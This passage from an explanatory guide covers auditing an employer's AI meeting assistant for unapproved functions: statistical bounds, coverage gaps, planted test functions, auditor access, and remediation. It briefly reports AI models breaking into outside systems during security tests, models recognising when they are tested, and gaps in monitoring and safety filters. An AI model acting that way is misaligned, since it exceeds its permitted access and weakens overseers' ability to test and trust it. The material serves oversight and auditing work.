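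Fifty is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number may be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits out of caution can backfire in later calculations. Suppose the same 600 summaries also contained no remarks about anyone's reliability. Adding the two limits would give a limit of 100 affected meetings a month. But none of the 600 summaries contained either kind of remark, so the limit for meetings with either kind is still 50. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining several upper bounds compounds the pessimism.

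### When the bound fails

The bound applies only to meetings like the ones the employer tested. Suppose one department has edited its summary template and uses it for 500 of the month's 10,000 meetings, while all 600 tests used the default template. The bound then limits mood remarks to about 48 of the other 9,500 summaries, but all 500 of the department's summaries could contain them.

Drawing the test meetings at random from real use helps but can still miss a rare setting. The March trial scored 20 of 10,000 meetings, so 600 random meetings would have about a 30% chance of including none of those 20. It is better to test every known setting separately and list those that nobody tested.

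The tests also have to be independent. Playing 60 recordings ten times each may provide little more evidence than 60 tests. That would raise the bound to about 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, which allows for up to 500 affected meetings a month.

Finally, the result depends on what the employer counts as a case, and a choice of definition like this can reverse a verdict. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the example of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending for American courts. The news organisation ProPublica found it biased against Black defendants, and the software's developer replied that it met a different definition of fairness.

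### Tests that understate an ability

A clean result is weaker evidence when the question is what a system could do, because the result depends on how hard the tester tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each prompt and measured the share that showed an unwanted behaviour. Many prompts that looked safe produced the behaviour in a small share of answers, often below 1%. If the share is 1%, a tester who tries the prompt ten times has less than a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour, and needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance.

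The team also used these shares to forecast risks in larger deployments. They used the ten highest shares to fit a curve for how the highest shares rise with the number of prompts, then extended it. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A supplier could do the same with recorded meetings, but the method relies on test inputs resembling real ones, so it would not help with a template that nobody tested.

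Weak prompts and tools also hide abilities. In the clinical calls, for example, the prompt greatly affected how often Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged frustration. A test account with no link to the HR system can't reveal what the assistant would do with HR data. A report that a system "cannot" do something should therefore describe the strongest prompts and tools the tester tried. Some current models also show signs of recognising tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

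### Combining methods that miss different things

Using several methods helps if they miss different functions. Suppose that, of all the unapproved functions a product might acquire, the inventory misses 40%, tests miss 30% and monitoring misses 50%. (These rates are invented.) If the errors are independent, the share that all three miss is:

0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6%

Now suppose that 20 of every 100 functions are invisible to all three methods. Each method's overall miss rate stays the same, so those 20 make up part of its misses:

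| Method | Misses out of 100 functions | Misses among the 80 visible ones |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 40 | 20, or 25% |
| Tests | 30 | 10, or 12.5% |
| Monitoring | 50 | 30, or 37.5% |

If the three methods' errors are independent for the 80 visible functions, all three methods miss 80 × 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.375, or about one. Adding the 20 invisible functions brings the undetected share to about 21%, more than three times the first estimate. Halving every percentage in the last column would lower the total only from 20.9% to 20.1%. The employer would gain much more by finding out why the 20 are invisible.

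Several things can make the methods miss the same functions:

- All three rely on the same vague list of approved functions.
- The inventory, the tests and the monitoring all cover the same few teams or accounts.
- The same language model grades the test results and the live summaries, so it overlooks the same wording in both.
- The function runs on the supplier's servers, and all the evidence about it comes from the supplier.

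Anthropic's 2026 search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests had a gap in coverage. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In August, while gathering files for METR, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, so reading the first 141,000 more carefully would not have uncovered it.

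Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but four cases are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 53% (the 95% upper bound). All four came from tests built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually alike.

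### Planted examples

An employer can measure its miss rate without waiting for real incidents by adding known unapproved functions to test copies of the product and checking whether the normal search finds them. Someone outside the search team should choose the functions and keep them secret. Some copies should have nothing added, because a team that expects to find something in every copy may start to see problems that aren't there.

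The employer can plant many functions in the meeting assistant without changing the model. It can add a line about attitudes to a template, turn on a trial feature or the memory, or connect a coaching app. The supplier would have to plant changes in the model itself, for example with an adapter. As in the other tests, the recordings should come from actors, not staff meetings.

Suppose the search team finds 17 of 20 planted functions. Its estimated miss rate is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. Even if it had found all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%.

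The employer can use the miss rate to interpret a clean search. Suppose it believed beforehand that there was a 30% chance the assistant had an unapproved function, and that the search never raises a false alarm on a clean product. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is:

0.30 × 0.15 ÷ (0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70) ≈ 6%

With a miss rate of 38%, it would be 14%.

The employer can also use planted functions to check whether the inventory, the tests and the monitoring miss the same things. If each looks separately for the same 20 functions, the employer can count how many all three miss. But people can only plant functions they can imagine, and real ones may be harder to find. For example, how often auditors found a hidden behaviour depended greatly on how the model had learned it. The measured miss rate is therefore probably lower than the real one.

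### How access and independence affect findings

According to the overview by Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams have full access to a system, outside auditors and regulators usually have partial access, and independent researchers and users see only inputs and outputs. Users may still notice failures that no controlled test produced.

Whether an auditor finds a problem can depend on the auditor's access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model for biological risks. SecureBio had versions with and without the separate filters that surround the model. The model refused every request in one dangerous set when the full safeguards were on, but an early version rarely refused with the filters off. An auditor with access only to the finished product would have reported a clean result. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings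 on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. The new version refused every request in the set even with the filters off.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on its own models suggest that access to confidential material also affects judgments about evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR, which had seen non-public material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. This time it agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

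A third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk of models acting against their developer's intentions. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

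These are individual cases, and three of them involve the same reviewer and company. They don't show how much an auditor's findings improve with each additional kind of access.

**Independence** matters as well. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that people outside a company find its internal audits less credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. An outside auditor is not fully independent either if the client can suppress the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers of published reviews can't tell how many others a company blocked. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. An employer that hires an auditor, or relies on one the supplier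 hired, should look for a similar clause.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for companies that develop leading models. At higher levels, auditors check more for themselves, with the eventual aim of ruling out deception as well as mistakes. The paper also argues that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too. By that standard, the employer can't get full assurance from an audit of the meeting assistant alone.

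### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge a clean result only if the report describes the search. The right-hand column gives invented entries for the meeting assistant.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Assistant 8.2 with the model dated 3 November, according to the supplier; hashes of all templates |
| Access | Settings, templates, stored outputs and network records, but not the model's weights; the employer paid, and nobody could veto the report |
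| Settings covered | The default template and 14 edited ones, memory on and off, every trial feature; not the mobile app |
| Inputs | 600 different staged meetings in English and German; any unstated mood, attitude or reliability counted as a finding |
| Miss rate on planted examples | 3 of 20 missed (15%, interval 3% to 38%); no false alarms on ten clean copies |
| Expiry date | 31 May 2027, or the next change to the model, templates, tools, inputs, memory or default settings, if that comes first |

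METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a good model for the opening lines. It gives the exact assessment period, 16 February to 16 March, and states whether important information was missing because of redactions.

The version is the hardest entry to verify, because the employer usually has only the supplier's word for it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets a supplier prove mathematically that an approved model produced a particular output, without revealing the model. The paper recommends the system for occasional audits, where its strong guarantees justify the computation it requires. It also describes a less computationally demanding approach by other researchers, which hides known inputs among the real ones and is likely to detect a swapped model. Employers can't yet expect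 either from an ordinary supplier.

### Steps after a finding

If the auditor finds an "engagement" score next to an employee's name, the employer should complete the first two steps within hours so that it can stop the function the same day.

1. **Confirm the finding.** Check which team, setting and version produced the score, then reproduce it with a staged meeting. Do not run the function on real staff again to see whether it works.
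2. **Preserve the evidence.** Export the settings, template text, field names, change logs and a few dated outputs before anyone switches anything off, because turning off a feature may delete its results. Limit access to two or three named people.
3. **Decide whether it is an ability or a function.** If the score appeared only because the auditor asked for it, it is an ability, and the employer may only need to restrict access and keep testing. If the product stores or displays the score in normal operation, it is a function, and the remaining steps apply.
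4. **Disable or remove it.** Start with whatever stops it fastest. Vadlamani and colleagues note that problems in deployed systems often can't wait for full retraining.
5. **Deal with the data already collected.** Trace the scores into exports, backups, appraisals and the supplier's systems, and ask whether the supplier trained a model on them. If a manager used them to set bonuses, someone should make those decisions again without them. Under the GDPR, employees can demand that the employer delete data it processed unlawfully, or ask it to lock the data instead, so the employer should tell them before it deletes everything.
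6. **Notify people.** Tell the affected employees and their representatives what the product recorded and who saw it. Tell the supplier too, since other customers may have the same setting. If recordings or scores reached someone without authorisation, this may be a personal data breach. The employer generally has 72 hours from learning of such a breach to report it to the data protection authority, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
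7. **Retest.** Repeat the test that found the function, with the same team's settings, and then look for the same cause elsewhere.

The rule of three also indicates how large the retest should be. If the assistant invented agreement in 3% of summaries before the repair and the repair had no effect, a retest of 100 summaries would come out clean only about 5% of the time. A retest of 20 would come out clean 54% of the time.

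### What each remedy leaves behind

| Remedy | What remains | How the function could return |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the feature off | The code, the model and often the old scores | Someone switches it on again, or an update resets the default |
| Filtering the output | The inference itself, possibly with hidden scores or logs | The wording gets past the filter, or a channel has no filter |
| Retraining the model | The old version, and often the underlying ability | A new prompt brings it out, or a later update restores the habit |
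| Removing the component or connection | Past data, backups, and similar abilities in other models | Someone reinstalls it, or another component takes over the job |

A switch is quick and easy to reverse, so it is a good first response but a poor permanent one. The employer should also check that the switch stops the calculation and doesn't just hide the score. If audio still goes to the speech-analysis service after the score disappears from the screen, the function may still be running.

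Output filters work only where they run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The meeting assistant could have a similar gap if the filter checked summaries on the website but not those it sends by email.

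A filter may also not solve the legal problem, because an assistant that scores employees' voices but hides the scores may still breach the EU ban. A filter makes more sense against false claims about colleagues in the chat window, because those claims do no harm if nobody receives them.

When a habit doesn't come from a component that can be removed, retraining can reduce it, but only someone with access to the model can do this. Retraining may also change other behaviour, so the employer needs to repeat all the tests afterwards. Returning to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is usually faster if the supplier still offers it.

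Removal is most complete when the prohibited function is a separate module. A general model has no such module, but the employer can often remove the input the function needs, such as the audio the summariser receives.

Each of the invented changes to the assistant needs a different remedy. The employer should switch off the March trial at once, then have the supplier remove the speech model from its account. For the June update, it should ask for the earlier model while the supplier retrains the new one. In September, it should restore the approved template, turn off the memory and deal with the stored profiles. If the employer only restored the template, the assistant could keep using what it had recorded about nearly all of the 2,000 staff.
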